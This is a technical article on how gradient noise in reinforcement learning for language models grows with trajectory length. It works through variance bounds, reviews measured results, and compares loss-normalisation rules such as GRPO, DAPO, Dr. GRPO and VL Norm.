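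Multiplying the scores by the reward can create positive covariances between them. Suppose two 50/50 words share a logit and the checker gives 1 only when they match. The product of the two scores is +0.25 in every rewarded trajectory, so $R^2 s_1 s_2$ averages 0.125, although $s_1 s_2$ averages zero. But a reward of 0 or 1 can't make a trajectory's sum of scores longer, because it either sets the sum to zero or leaves it unchanged. The covariances of all pairs combined can therefore add at most an amount proportional to $T$. Since the number of pairs grows as $T^2$, the average covariance must shrink at least as fast as $1/T$.

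Suppose a long trajectory consists of $T$ word choices, each a 50/50 choice governed by the same logit, so that the summed score has a variance of $T/4$. With a 50% success rate, the worst possible reward goes to exactly the half of trajectories whose sums lie farthest from zero. The expected squared gradient is then about 0.93 × $T/4$, compared with 0.5 × $T/4$ for a reward unrelated to the words. The covariances therefore less than double the noise, and the factor is the same at any large length. They matter more when success is rare. If only the most extreme 1% of trajectories earn a reward, the expected squared gradient is about 8.5 times that of an unrelated reward with the same success rate, though it is still below $T/4$.

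At a success rate of one half, subtracting the baseline removes this effect completely. The squared advantage is 1/4 in every trajectory, so

$$\mathbb{E}[A^2\,s_i\cdot s_j] \;=\; \tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}[s_i\cdot s_j] \;=\; 0$$

for every pair, and the variance of the whole gradient is exactly

$$V \;=\; \tfrac14\sum_t\mathbb{E}\|s_t\|^2 \;-\;\|g\|^2 ,$$

where $g$ is the average gradient. The shared advantage explains why quadratic growth seems plausible. One lucky success multiplies all the scores by the same positive number, so it looks as though all the errors should add up in the same direction. But the scores themselves point in different directions, and a common multiplier doesn't align them.

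A proof that doesn't use this cancellation gives a bound that is quadratic in length. *Hölder Policy Optimisation* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that each token's score has length at most $M$. Its variance bound has no length factor because its objective averages over tokens. For a sum over a fixed number of tokens $T$, the same reasoning gives $M^2T^2$, which allows for every score pointing the same way. For another result, the paper assumes that the token gradients within a sequence are approximately orthogonal. Plain policy-gradient training on fresh samples doesn't need this assumption, because scores at different positions are orthogonal on average.

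However, the score is guaranteed to average zero only if the samples come from the model being trained. Suppose the text generator writes "So" 60% of the time, but the model being trained assigns it a probability of 50%. The score then averages +0.1. Over $T$ such choices, the expected square of the sum is $0.24\,T + 0.01\,T^2$, and the quadratic term is larger when $T$ exceeds 24. GRPO's probability ratio restores the zero average, but a mismatch that training doesn't correct, or corrects only within clipping limits, can make noise grow faster than length.

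### Rewards at every step

Control tasks, such as teaching a simulated robot to run, often give a reward after every action. The total reward can then grow with the length of the trajectory, which changes the calculation. If each reward has a magnitude of at most $r_{\max}$, the total can reach $T r_{\max}$, and the bound becomes

$$V \;\le\; (T r_{\max})^2\cdot C\,T \;=\; C\,r_{\max}^2\,T^3 .$$

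Wei and colleagues prove both this cubic bound and the linear one. They follow a variance calculation from *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2019). Papini and colleagues wanted to choose step sizes and batch sizes so that training would, with high probability, never make a controller worse.

Two of the three factors of $T$ in the bound come from the size of the reward. Dividing the total reward by $T$ removes them and makes the bound linear again, but it also divides the average gradient by $T$, so the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't change. A task with a cubic bound therefore doesn't necessarily have noisier gradients, relative to the signal, than a task with a linear bound.

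The variance can also grow quadratically. If each step adds independent random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the reward and a baseline removes the expected total, the squared advantage averages $T\sigma^2$. The sum of squared scores is also proportional to $T$, so the product grows as $T^2$. Li and colleagues calculate that leaving out the rewards that came before a token removes about half of the reward noise over a trajectory. That halves the variance in this case but doesn't change its growth rate.

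| Quantity | Growth with length | Factor from 1,000 to 16,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Credit of one incidental token | None | 1 |
| Summed gradient, one bounded final reward | Linear | 16 |
| Summed gradient, independent reward noise at every step | Quadratic | 256 |
| Upper bound for bounded rewards accumulated over all steps | Cubic | 4,096 |

Another result from control theory relies on discounting rewards, so it doesn't help when the only reward arrives at the end. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (Xu, Gao and Gu, 2019) reports that the variance does not depend on length when each action receives credit only for later rewards. Its setting multiplies a reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1, so late rewards hardly count. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a reward after 16,000 tokens would be multiplied by about one ten-millionth, which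 shrinks the signal along with the noise.

### From variance to signal-to-noise ratio

Whether noise slows learning depends on the size of the average gradient. In the interview, Jang imagined 100 games of 300 moves between evenly matched players, with one game decided by a single unusually good move. Only that move, out of 30,000, contains anything worth learning.

The noise scale, written $\nu$, measures this as the variance per trajectory divided by the squared length of the average gradient. Averaging over $N$ independent trajectories divides the variance by $N$, so the signal-to-noise ratio of a batch is $\sqrt{N/\nu}$. Proposition 1 in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* limits how fast $\nu$ can grow. It assumes that:

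- the policy and the distribution of tasks are fixed;
- the final reward lies between 0 and 1 at every length;
- every token's mean squared score is at most $C$;
- the average gradient $g$ has a length of at least $m > 0$;
- neither $C$ nor $m$ depends on $T$.

Under these assumptions,

$$V \le C\,T \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nu \;\le\; \frac{C\,T}{\|g\|^2}-1 \;\le\; \frac{C\,T}{m^2}-1 .$$

If the noise scale grows in proportion to trajectory length $T$, then when trajectories become 16 times as long, a batch needs 16 times as many of them to keep the same signal-to-noise ratio. With the same number of trajectories, the ratio falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

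The proposition gives an upper bound, so it doesn't show that the noise scale must rise with trajectory length. *VL Norm* (2025) does measure roughly linear growth in gradient variance for a language model. The bound also depends on the assumption about $m$. If the norm of the average gradient halves when the trajectory length doubles, the bound on $\nu$ grows eightfold instead of twofold. In the control tasks that Wei and colleagues studied, the average gradient was larger at longer horizons.

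The paper also lists methods its proof doesn't cover, including GRPO's group baseline and averaging over trajectories of different lengths. The linear bound extends to the group baseline with one extra step. Dr. GRPO's advantages lie between −1 and 1, so they can't increase the norm of a trajectory's summed score. The squared norm of an average of vectors is at most the average of their squared norms, so the expected squared norm of a group's gradient is still at most $CT$. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, can raise an advantage to at most $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 3.87 in a group of 16. This loosens the bound by a constant factor, but the bound still grows linearly with length.

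### Uncertain tokens, not all tokens

The bound treats every token as if it had the largest possible mean squared score. Most tokens in a reasoning trajectory have a much smaller one. A network's final layer produces one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the score with respect to these logits is simple. It is 1 minus the token's probability for the token the model sampled, and minus the probability for every other token. Li and colleagues show that its squared length is

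$$1 - 2\,\pi(y_t) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2 ,$$

where $\pi(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ given the prefix. Averaging over the token the model might sample gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\|s_t\|^2 \mid h_t\,\big] \;=\; 1-\sum_v \pi(v)^2 .$$

This is also the probability that two independent draws at the same position produce different tokens. It is zero when the next token is certain and always less than 1, so the limit $C$ always exists in logit space.

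| Probabilities of the next token | Mean squared score in logit space |
|---|---|
| 99.9% and 0.1% | 0.002 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.02 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.18 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 |
| Ten equally likely tokens | 0.90 |

(A 50/50 choice has a value of 0.50 in this table and 0.25 in the earlier examples because each option now has a logit of its own.)

In a trajectory of 10,000 tokens where 1,000 are even choices between two words and the other 9,000 are 99.9% certain, the even choices contribute 500 to the total and the predictable tokens contribute 18. Adding another 10,000 predictable tokens, for example by copying out long expressions, would double the length but raise the total by only 4%. Doubling the number of even choices instead would nearly double the total.

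Training changes the network's parameters, which affect the logits, so a result about the logits has to be extended to the parameters. For the final layer, the gradient's length is the length of the logit score times the length of the layer's input, which a normalisation step keeps nearly constant. Extending this to the rest of the network requires assuming that gradients pass back through the earlier layers without favouring any direction. Li and colleagues call this assumption standard, but it is an approximation.

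Li and colleagues used the logit formula to estimate the total squared score of trajectories produced during training. The totals varied widely among trajectories of the same length, and a longer trajectory could have a lower total than a shorter one for the same prompt. Since no token can reduce the total, this can happen only if the longer trajectory's tokens are more predictable on average. They also tried baselines that gave some trajectories more weight than others in the group's average reward. Training collapsed early when the weight was length, but stayed stable for longer when it was the estimated total squared score.

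Trajectory length is a reasonable proxy for noise only when uncertain choices occur at a steady rate. Noise would grow faster than length if the model explored more alternatives as it thought longer, and more slowly if it mostly restated earlier results.

### A wording habit in 1,000 and 16,000 tokens

Suppose the model that opens sentences with "So" or "Thus" makes this choice at even odds 10 times in a trajectory of 1,000 tokens, or 160 times in one of 16,000, and one parameter governs all of these choices. With a success rate of one half, each choice again adds 0.0625 to the variance, and the cross terms are zero. The total variance is 0.625 for the short trajectory and 10 for the long one, with standard deviations of 0.79 and 3.16.

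None of this noise has a preferred direction. To add a signal, suppose that one decisive choice depends on the same parameter. The model chooses between two methods at even odds and succeeds 60% of the time with the first and 40% with the second. The mean push towards the first method is a quarter of the difference, or 0.05. The choice also adds its own variance, so the noise scale of the short trajectory is

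$$\nu \;=\; \frac{11/16 - 0.05^2}{0.05^2} \;=\; 274 ,$$

and the corresponding figure for the long trajectory is 4,024.

| | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the wording habit | 10 | 160 |
| Standard deviation of the habit's summed credit | 0.79 | 3.16 |
| Mean push from the decisive choice | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Trajectories at which signal equals noise | 274 | 4,024 |
| Tokens in those trajectories | 274,000 | 64 million |
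| Chance that a batch of 1,024 trajectories pushes the wrong way | about 3% | about 31% |

Even when the signal equals the noise, the update goes in the wrong direction about one time in six. Halving the noise relative to the signal requires four times as many trajectories.

The variance grows linearly with length, but the number of tokens needed to average it out grows roughly with the square, as the row for tokens shows. The long case needs about 15 times as many trajectories, each 16 times as long, so the model must write about 235 times as much text to get the same signal-to-noise ratio.

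The example depends on the wording habit and the decisive choice sharing a parameter. If each had its own, the decisive choice would have a variance of 0.06 and a noise scale of 24, regardless of trajectory length. The habit would still drift at random, but it wouldn't hide the signal. Real networks lie between these extremes. They use the same parameters at every position, but different tokens may push those parameters in largely different directions. How much trajectory length interferes with learning a particular decision depends on how much those directions overlap.

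### When decisive tokens multiply too

A longer trajectory may also contain more decisions that matter. Suppose the 16,000-token trajectory has 16 decisive choices instead of one, each at even odds and all pushing the shared parameter in the same direction. Whether the credit is noisier then depends on how much each choice still affects success.

| Decisive choices in 16,000 tokens | Difference each makes to the success rate | Total mean push | Noise scale |
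|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 percentage points | 0.05 | 4,024 |
| 16 | 1.25 points | 0.05 | 4,399 |
| 16 | 5 points | 0.20 | 274 |
| 16 | 19.6 points | 0.79 | 17 |

When the effect of each choice falls to a sixteenth of its former size, the total signal is no larger, and the extra choices add a little noise. When it falls only to a quarter, the noise scale is the same as for the 1,000-token trajectory, and the extra length does no harm. The last row shows the largest average effect that 16 independent even choices can have on a single binary outcome, which occurs when the majority of the choices decides the outcome.

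The table reflects a general limit on the signal. The squared norm of the average gradient can't exceed the average squared norm, which is at most $CT$ for a trajectory of length $T$. The signal therefore grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, which at best matches the growth of the noise.

Many reasoning tasks are less favourable than that, because one wrong step can make the answer wrong. Suppose success requires every decisive choice to be right, and the overall success rate stays at one half. With one such choice, the mean push towards the right option is 0.25. With 16, the model must get each one right about 96% of the time, and the total mean push is 0.34. This total never exceeds 0.35, however many steps the chain has. With the same wording habit, the noise scale rises from 10 for the short trajectory to about 87 for the long one. Lengthening a chain that already has many steps adds almost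 no signal, but each further use of the habit adds as much noise as the last.

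## What do measured gradients show about length?

Only measurement can show how much noise a real model's tokens contribute and whether the average gradient grows or shrinks with length. In the most direct test on a language model, gradient variance rose roughly in proportion to response length. In control tasks, the noise scale also rose with length, though unevenly. Both comparisons mix length with other differences, such as difficulty, so neither isolates the effect of length.

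### 128 responses to one question

*VL Norm* sampled 128 responses from Qwen2.5-7B, at temperature 1, to one mathematics question picked at random from a training set. It computed each response's gradient $g_i$ without dividing by length, and used the average of the 128 gradients, $\bar g$, to estimate the true mean. It then plotted the squared deviation $\|g_i-\bar g\|^2$ against the response's length.

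The deviation rose roughly in proportion to length. This plot covered only the last layer's query, key and value matrices, which control how each token draws on earlier ones. The researchers found the same pattern in the last layer for two more questions, and they also saw it in the attention matrices and feed-forward block of the 14th layer.

These gradients come from an actual language model, so the result is real support for linear growth. But it covers only a few questions and one model, and the paper gives no fitted slope, so somewhat faster or slower growth would be hard to rule out by eye.

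The experiment also measures only noise, not signal. The average of $N$ noisy gradients has an expected squared length $1+\nu/N$ times that of the true mean gradient. If the noise scale $\nu$ were 4,024, as in the earlier example of a 16,000-token trajectory, the average of 128 gradients would have an expected squared length about 32 times that of the true mean. Using this average in place of the true mean changes the deviations by only about 1% on average, but the error in its length rules out a reliable estimate of the noise scale from so few responses.

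### Long responses differ in more than length

A model often writes more when it has trouble reaching an answer. Its longer responses to a question may therefore be wrong more often, or contain more uncertain choices per thousand tokens. Either difference can change the slope of deviation against length.

Correctness matters because the plotted gradient includes the advantage. With a success rate of $p$, a correct response has a squared advantage of $(1-p)^2$ and a wrong one has $p^2$. Suppose every token contributes the same noise, correct responses have 1,000 tokens, and wrong ones have 2,000. If we ignore the small mean gradient, the typical deviations compare as follows.

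| Success rate on the question | Squared advantage, correct | Squared advantage, wrong | Deviation of a wrong response relative to a correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 18 times |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 times |
| 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.22 times |

Length alone accounts for a factor of 2 in every row. On the easier question, the wrong responses look far noisier than this factor would explain, and on the harder question, the longer responses have smaller deviations. The plots in *VL Norm* don't separate correct from wrong responses. If they did, the two kinds should lie along separate lines, with slopes proportional to their squared advantages, and each line would give a cleaner estimate of the effect of length.

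This may also explain why the results in *VL Norm* appear to conflict with the estimates of Li and colleagues, in which longer responses to a prompt could have *smaller* total squared scores. Those estimates omit the advantage, while the deviations in *VL Norm* come from real gradients and include it. The two groups also used different models, so both results can be right.

Comparisons between prompts have a similar problem, since harder problems tend to draw longer responses and have lower success rates. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of how reasoning deteriorates in agents during reinforcement learning, proves an upper limit on a prompt's signal-to-noise ratio:

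$$\mathrm{SNR} \;\le\; \sqrt{G}\;\frac{\sqrt{\text{reward variance}}}{\sigma},$$

where $G$ is the number of trajectories and $\sigma$ is a noise level for the prompt. A reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, but only 0.0475 at 5%. If $\sigma$ stays the same, the limit is 2.3 times lower for the harder prompt, and restoring it takes about 5.3 times as many trajectories. A comparison of short, easy problems with long, hard ones could therefore show a falling signal-to-noise ratio even if length had no effect.

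Long sequences don't always give noisy gradients. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026), a paper on the Muon optimizer, reports a much lower signal-to-noise ratio in reinforcement learning with checkable rewards than in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce a given answer. Both methods add up one score per token, but in fine-tuning the tokens come from the given answer instead of the model's own random draws, so their scores need not average to zero and can add up to a strong signal. The paper's analysis assumes that scores are uncorrelated and have constant variance, so the linear growth of noise variance with length follows from these assumptions and was not measured.

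### Does high variance cause training to collapse?

Training on long responses sometimes goes well for hundreds of steps and then fails abruptly. Li and colleagues saw this with Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, using groups of 16 responses of up to 8,192 tokens each. The gradient norm surged, and the model's score on the AIME 2025 competition problems fell. Their estimate of gradient variance also rose, and they conclude that high variance triggered the surge in the norm.

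The two curves would rise together whatever the cause. For a batch of $N$ independent trajectories,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2 \;=\; \|g\|^2+\frac{V}{N},$$

so the length of a batch gradient already includes its noise. With a noise scale of 4,024 and a batch of 1,024, noise makes up about 80% of the expected squared length. In such a run, a surge in gradient length and a surge in variance are largely the same event.

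The variance estimate is also limited because anything that flattens the model's token probabilities would raise it, including damage from an earlier bad update. Li and colleagues used the logit formula for the squared score, which gives larger values when the model is less certain of its next token. Computing a separate gradient for each trajectory instead would have taken a lot of compute.

One candidate for such damage is a mismatch between the program that samples responses and the program that trains the model. The two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with the same parameters, and this can make noise grow faster than length. The mismatch also grew in the failing runs. Noisy updates could have changed the model in a way that increased the mismatch, or the mismatch could have grown first and produced the noise.

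Experiments that change one suspected cause are more informative than the order of the curves. When Li and colleagues replaced the group average with a baseline designed to reduce variance, training stayed stable. Standard training also collapsed earlier with smaller groups, which average away less noise. Corrections for the software mismatch reduced the instability in single-turn reasoning but largely failed when the model used tools over several turns. These results make it likely that variance contributes to collapse. They don't show that variance is the only cause, because the new baseline also kept the mismatch small.

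Measured gradients provide less evidence about length. Runs with the new baseline remained stable when the researchers raised the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, and from 5 to 10 turns in tool use. This shows that training with longer trajectories can be stable, but comparing lengths under the standard method would be more informative. If longer trajectories cause collapse through noise, standard training should fail sooner at 16,000 tokens than at 8,000 on the same problems, and a larger batch should delay the failure.

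The new baseline weights each response by its accumulated squared scores up to a given token. A version that used only the current token's squared score trained less well, and Li and colleagues infer that scores at different positions are significantly correlated. This seems to contradict the cancellation of cross terms, but their own derivation uses the zero-average property, which rules out such correlations for samples from the model being trained. A weight based on one token is erratic, and the reward can create correlations that the scores alone don't have, so either could explain the weaker result.

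### The noise scale from 5 to 200 actions

Wei and colleagues measured both signal and noise in two simulated control tasks. In Pendulum, a controller swings up a pole and balances it, and in HalfCheetah, it makes a jointed figure run. Episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions. They averaged the rewards over each episode, rescaled the average to between 0 and 1, and gave it only at the end.

They estimated each frozen controller's true gradient from about two million trajectories. To get the noise scale, they computed 128 separate GRPO gradients, each from 65,536 trajectories, and measured their scatter. This was practical because the HalfCheetah controller has only 5,772 parameters.

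When the number of actions increased 40-fold, from 5 to 200, the noise scale rose 28-fold in HalfCheetah and 41-fold in Pendulum. Pendulum's result at the intermediate horizon does not fit linear growth, even though its overall rise nearly matches the increase in length.

| | 5 actions | 25 actions | 200 actions | Increase from 5 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HalfCheetah** | | | | |
| Noise scale | 144 | 1,949 | 4,032 | 28 times |
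| Squared average gradient | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 2 times |
| Product of the two | 0.029 | 0.58 | 1.6 | 56 times |
| **Pendulum** | | | | |
| Noise scale | 13 | 447 | 533 | 41 times |
| Squared average gradient | 0.0002 | 0.0011 | 0.0060 | 30 times |
| Product of the two | 0.0026 | 0.49 | 3.2 | about 1,200 times |

In Pendulum, the noise scale rose 34-fold when the horizon grew 5-fold, but only another 19% when the horizon grew a further 8-fold. HalfCheetah shows a milder version of this pattern.

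The products in the table are proportional to the variance of the GRPO gradient, by the definition of the noise scale. In Pendulum, that variance grew about 1,200-fold, but the noise scale grew only 41-fold because the average gradient also became stronger. Since the 41-fold rise is the net result of two large changes, its closeness to 40 is probably a coincidence.

The reward is a likely reason for such steep growth. A controller can hardly change where the pendulum goes in five actions, so trajectories from the same start earn almost the same score, and subtracting the group average removes nearly all of the score. The noise scale for the untrained Pendulum controller at 5 actions was about 70,000 without a baseline and 10 with one. Scores differ more in longer episodes because the actions have more time to affect them. The variance of a binary reward for a correct answer, by contrast,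 depends only on the success rate.

Wei and colleagues also report the variance without a baseline. This is a cleaner test of how the sum of scores grows, because the size of the average reward dominates and differences between scores matter little. In HalfCheetah, the variance rose about 42-fold as the horizon increased 40-fold, which is nearly linear. In Pendulum, it rose about 85-fold because the largest mean squared score per action roughly tripled.

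Another problem with that tripling is that each horizon had its own trained controllers. The researchers trained the Pendulum controllers with batches of 16, 64 and 1,024 trajectories at the three horizons, because larger batches had finished learning too early at the shorter ones. They used a single seed per run and measured only until improvement levelled off, because the true gradient shrinks near the end of training, which inflates the noise scale. The controller and its stage of training therefore varied along with the horizon.

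As these controllers become more certain, their scores grow. They draw continuous actions from a bell curve, and when the curve is narrower, a small shift in its centre changes the probabilities more. A language model's logit scores shrink as it becomes more certain, so the noise could change in opposite directions as a controller and a language model learn.

The same researchers trained language-model agents with contexts of up to 65,536 tokens, but measured how the noise scale changes with horizon only in the control tasks. They note that their two language-model settings, short mathematics problems and long terminal tasks, differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of horizon.

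### Changing the horizon while keeping the task

An older experiment avoids some of these problems by changing only how training assigns credit. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) had an agent label handwritten digits and immediately rewarded each guess with 1 or 0. The digits were independent, so a guess did not affect later rewards.

The ideal credit for a guess would use only its own reward. Instead, the researchers added all later rewards, discounted by a factor of $\gamma = 1-2/(h+1)$ per step, and varied the horizon length $h$ from 1 to 256. At $h=1$ the later rewards count for nothing. At larger values they add noise from guesses about other digits. If each reward has variance $\sigma^2$ and a baseline removes its average, the reward noise in one guess's credit is

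$$\sigma^2\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{2k} \;=\; \sigma^2\,\frac{(h+1)^2}{4h}.$$

This is $\sigma^2$ at $h=1$ and about $64.5\,\sigma^2$ at $h=256$. The average credit, the digits, the network and the best strategy are the same in both cases.

The study measured learning rather than gradients. Its main question was how the best model size depends on available compute, and this relationship followed a power law across its environments. Changing the horizon mostly changed the law's coefficient rather than its exponent, as one would expect if each horizon multiplied the experience needed by a fixed factor. Longer horizons also seemed to reduce the benefit of extra experience, but Hilton and colleagues attribute at least part of this to models that had not trained for long enough.

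The experiment shows how to isolate the effect of the horizon, but its noise comes from crediting one guess with the rewards of many others. When reasoning is trained on outcome rewards, one reward is instead applied to many tokens, and most of the accumulated noise comes from those tokens' scores.

### The missing measurement

A comparable test for language models would add irrelevant text of a chosen length without changing the problem. It would use a frozen model and a set of problems that the model solves about half the time. Before each solution, the model would write a passage of 0, 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000 tokens on an unrelated subject. The model has to sample this passage itself, because text supplied by the experimenter is part of the prompt and receives no credit.

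The passage could still distract the model and lower its success rate. To prevent this, the experimenter can block the solution's tokens from attending to the passage and number their positions as if the passage weren't there. The passage then cannot affect the answer, so every token in it is incidental. The success rate and average gradient stay the same however long the passage is.

With a fixed baseline, the passage should add exactly the summed credit variance of its tokens, so measuring the amount of added noise would mostly test the software. Measuring the noise's direction would be more valuable, because noise along the average gradient is what makes an update point the wrong way. Researchers could do this by projecting the passage's credit onto the average gradient of the solutions.

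Two variations would separate effects that occur together in ordinary trajectories. In the first, the model would copy a list instead of writing freely, which would keep the number of tokens the same but remove most of the uncertain choices. In the second, the solution could attend to the passage, and any fall in the success rate would show how much harder the extra text makes the problem.

The measurement needs a correction for noise in the average gradient. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026), a paper on training search models, applies one to 64 gradients computed from the same frozen model and data. With an average gradient $\bar g$ and an estimated variance $\hat V$, the estimate of the squared signal is

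$$\hat S^2 \;=\; \|\bar g\|^2-\frac{\hat V}{N}.$$

Sixty-four gradients suffice when each contains more signal than noise, as with the method that paper proposed. At a noise scale of 4,024, noise would contribute about 63 times as much as signal to $\|\bar g\|^2$, so a small error in $\hat V$ would outweigh the signal. Thousands of trajectories would be a more realistic minimum.

Storing that many gradients is feasible. In a separate check on group size, Wei and colleagues compressed each response's gradient over all of a language model's parameters into 65,536 numbers, approximately preserving the gradients' lengths and the angles between them. Sampling is also feasible, since about 4,000 trajectories of 16,000 tokens total 64 million tokens, about as many as four rounds of training with 1,024 such trajectories each.

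## What changes when the loss is divided by length?

The gradients in the 128-response measurement were plain sums over tokens, but most training programs divide by length at some point. Division shrinks every token's contribution to the gradient, and it removes some of the extra noise of long trajectories when trajectories in a group differ in length. But dividing each trajectory's loss by its own length also makes the average credit nonzero for tokens that only lengthen or shorten the text.

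### Four rules

Write $g_i$ for the undivided gradient of trajectory $i$ (its advantage times the sum of its token scores) and $T_i$ for its length. Four rules for combining a group of $G$ trajectories are:

$$\text{GRPO:}\;\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{g_i}{T_i} \qquad\qquad \text{DAPO:}\;\; \frac{\sum_i g_i}{\sum_i T_i}$$

$$\text{Dr. GRPO:}\;\; \frac{1}{GM}\sum_i g_i \qquad\qquad \text{VL Norm:}\;\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \frac{T_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j T_j^{-\alpha}}\; g_i$$

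GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each trajectory, then over trajectories. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, sums the loss over all tokens and divides by the number of tokens. Its formula counts the tokens in one group, while *VL Norm* describes the same rule as counting those in the whole batch. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant $M$, such as the maximum length allowed. VL Norm weights each trajectory by $L^{-\alpha}$, where $L$ is its length and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and rescales the weights to sum to $1/M$. At $\alpha=0$ it is the same as Dr. GRPO.

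The table shows the number that multiplies each token's credit, in millionths, for a group of two trajectories of 1,000 and 9,000 tokens, with $M$ set to 10,000.

| Rule | Token in the 1,000-token trajectory | Token in the 9,000-token trajectory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 500 | 56 | 9 |
| DAPO | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Dr. GRPO | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| VL Norm, $\alpha=1$ | 90 | 10 | 9 |
| VL Norm, $\alpha=0.75$ | 84 | 16 | 5.2 |

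DAPO and Dr. GRPO both weight all tokens equally, and their updates for this group differ only by a factor of two. GRPO and VL Norm with $\alpha=1$ both give a token in the short trajectory nine times the weight of one in the long trajectory, and their updates differ only by a factor of 5.6.

People can easily pick one of these rules without noticing. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from training, averaging over all tokens differs from averaging over each response first by a single line of code. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* examined five open-source implementations of PPO, the critic-based method from which GRPO descends, and found that all five divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't.

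### Why GRPO ranks as less noisy

*VL Norm* compares the rules by assuming that trajectories are independent and that each trajectory's gradient has mean $g$, the true gradient, whatever its length $T_i$, and variance $v\,T_i$ for some constant $v$. Each rule's relative noise is the standard deviation of its update divided by the norm of the update's mean. This equals $c=\sqrt{v}/\lVert g\rVert$ times a factor that depends only on the trajectory lengths.

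| Rule | Mean | Variance | Relative noise, divided by $c$ | For 1,000 and 9,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | $\frac{g}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{T_i}$ | $\frac{v}{G^2}\sum_i\frac{1}{T_i}$ | $1\big/\sqrt{\sum_i 1/T_i}$ | 30 |
| DAPO | $\frac{G\,g}{\sum_i T_i}$ | $\frac{v}{\sum_i T_i}$ | $\frac{1}{G}\sqrt{\sum_i T_i}$ | 50 |
| Dr. GRPO | $\frac{g}{M}$ | $\frac{v}{G^2M^2}\sum_i T_i$ | $\frac{1}{G}\sqrt{\sum_i T_i}$ | 50 |
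| VL Norm, $\alpha=1$ | $\frac{g}{M}$ | $\frac{v}{M^2\sum_i 1/T_i}$ | $1\big/\sqrt{\sum_i 1/T_i}$ | 30 |

The squared relative noise is $c^2/G$ times an average length. For DAPO and Dr. GRPO this is the ordinary average, and for GRPO and VL Norm it is the harmonic mean, which is the inverse of the average of $1/T_i$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary average, and the two are equal only when all the lengths are equal. GRPO's relative noise is therefore at or below that of DAPO and Dr. GRPO, because GRPO gives noisier measurements less weight.

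In the example, the averages are 5,000 and 1,800 tokens, so DAPO would need 2.8 times as many groups as GRPO for the same signal-to-noise ratio. With lengths of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, it would need only 12.5% more. VL Norm with $\alpha=0.75$ has a relative noise of 30.6 in the example, so it gives long trajectories more weight with almost no added noise.

A smaller value in the variance column does not always mean less relative noise. When all trajectories have length $T$, GRPO's variance is $v/(GT)$, which falls as $T$ grows. Going from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens divides the variance by 16 but the squared mean by 256, so the relative noise rises fourfold, as it does under the other three rules. A factor shared by every trajectory scales signal and noise equally, so it changes only the step size, and an optimizer such as Adam undoes most of that change. Dividing by length therefore reduces relative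 noise only by shifting weight between trajectories of unequal length.

### A push on length

The proof that an incidental token's average credit is zero holds only if the token cannot influence the factor that multiplies its credit. Dividing by the trajectory's own length breaks this condition because a token can change that length. For example, a remark that introduces a useless check may add 1,000 tokens without changing the chance of success.

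Let $p$ be the model's success rate on the prompt, which serves as the baseline, and $q$ its chance of success from the prefix $h$. Suppose that the token doesn't affect the reward and that, once the model has chosen it, the final length is independent of the reward. With weight $1/T$, the average credit is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{(R-p)\,s_t}{T}\,\Big|\,h\right] \;=\; (q-p)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{s_t}{T}\,\Big|\,h\right].$$

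Without the division, the last factor would be the average score, which is zero. With it, the scores of tokens that lead to short trajectories count for more. For an even choice between a token that leads to length $T_{\text{short}}$ and one that leads to $T_{\text{long}}$, the average push towards the shorter option is

$$\tfrac14\,(q-p)\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{short}}}-\frac{1}{T_{\text{long}}}\right).$$

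Training favours tokens that shorten the text when the expected reward from the prefix is above the prompt's average, and tokens that lengthen it when the expected reward is below that average.

Suppose the model solves a problem half the time and has reached a prefix from which it succeeds 80% of the time. It is equally likely to answer at once, for 1,000 tokens in total, or add a useless check, for 2,000. The average push towards answering at once is 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.0005, or 0.0000375. This is large relative to the weights, which average 0.00075 per token. At that weight, a choice with no effect on length would need to change the success rate by 20 percentage points to get the same average credit. From a prefix with a 20% chance of success, an equally strong push favours the useless check.

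To put the other rules on the same scale, suppose the group contains 15 more trajectories of 1,500 tokens each and the baseline is still fixed.

| Rule | Change in success rate that would earn the same average credit |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 20 percentage points |
| VL Norm, $\alpha=1$ | 19 points |
| VL Norm, $\alpha=0.75$ | 14 points |
| DAPO, dividing by the group's total length | 1 point |
| Dr. GRPO | 0 |

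DAPO creates a small push on length because a trajectory's own length is one of the 16 lengths added up in the divisor. With a batch of a thousand trajectories, this push would practically disappear.

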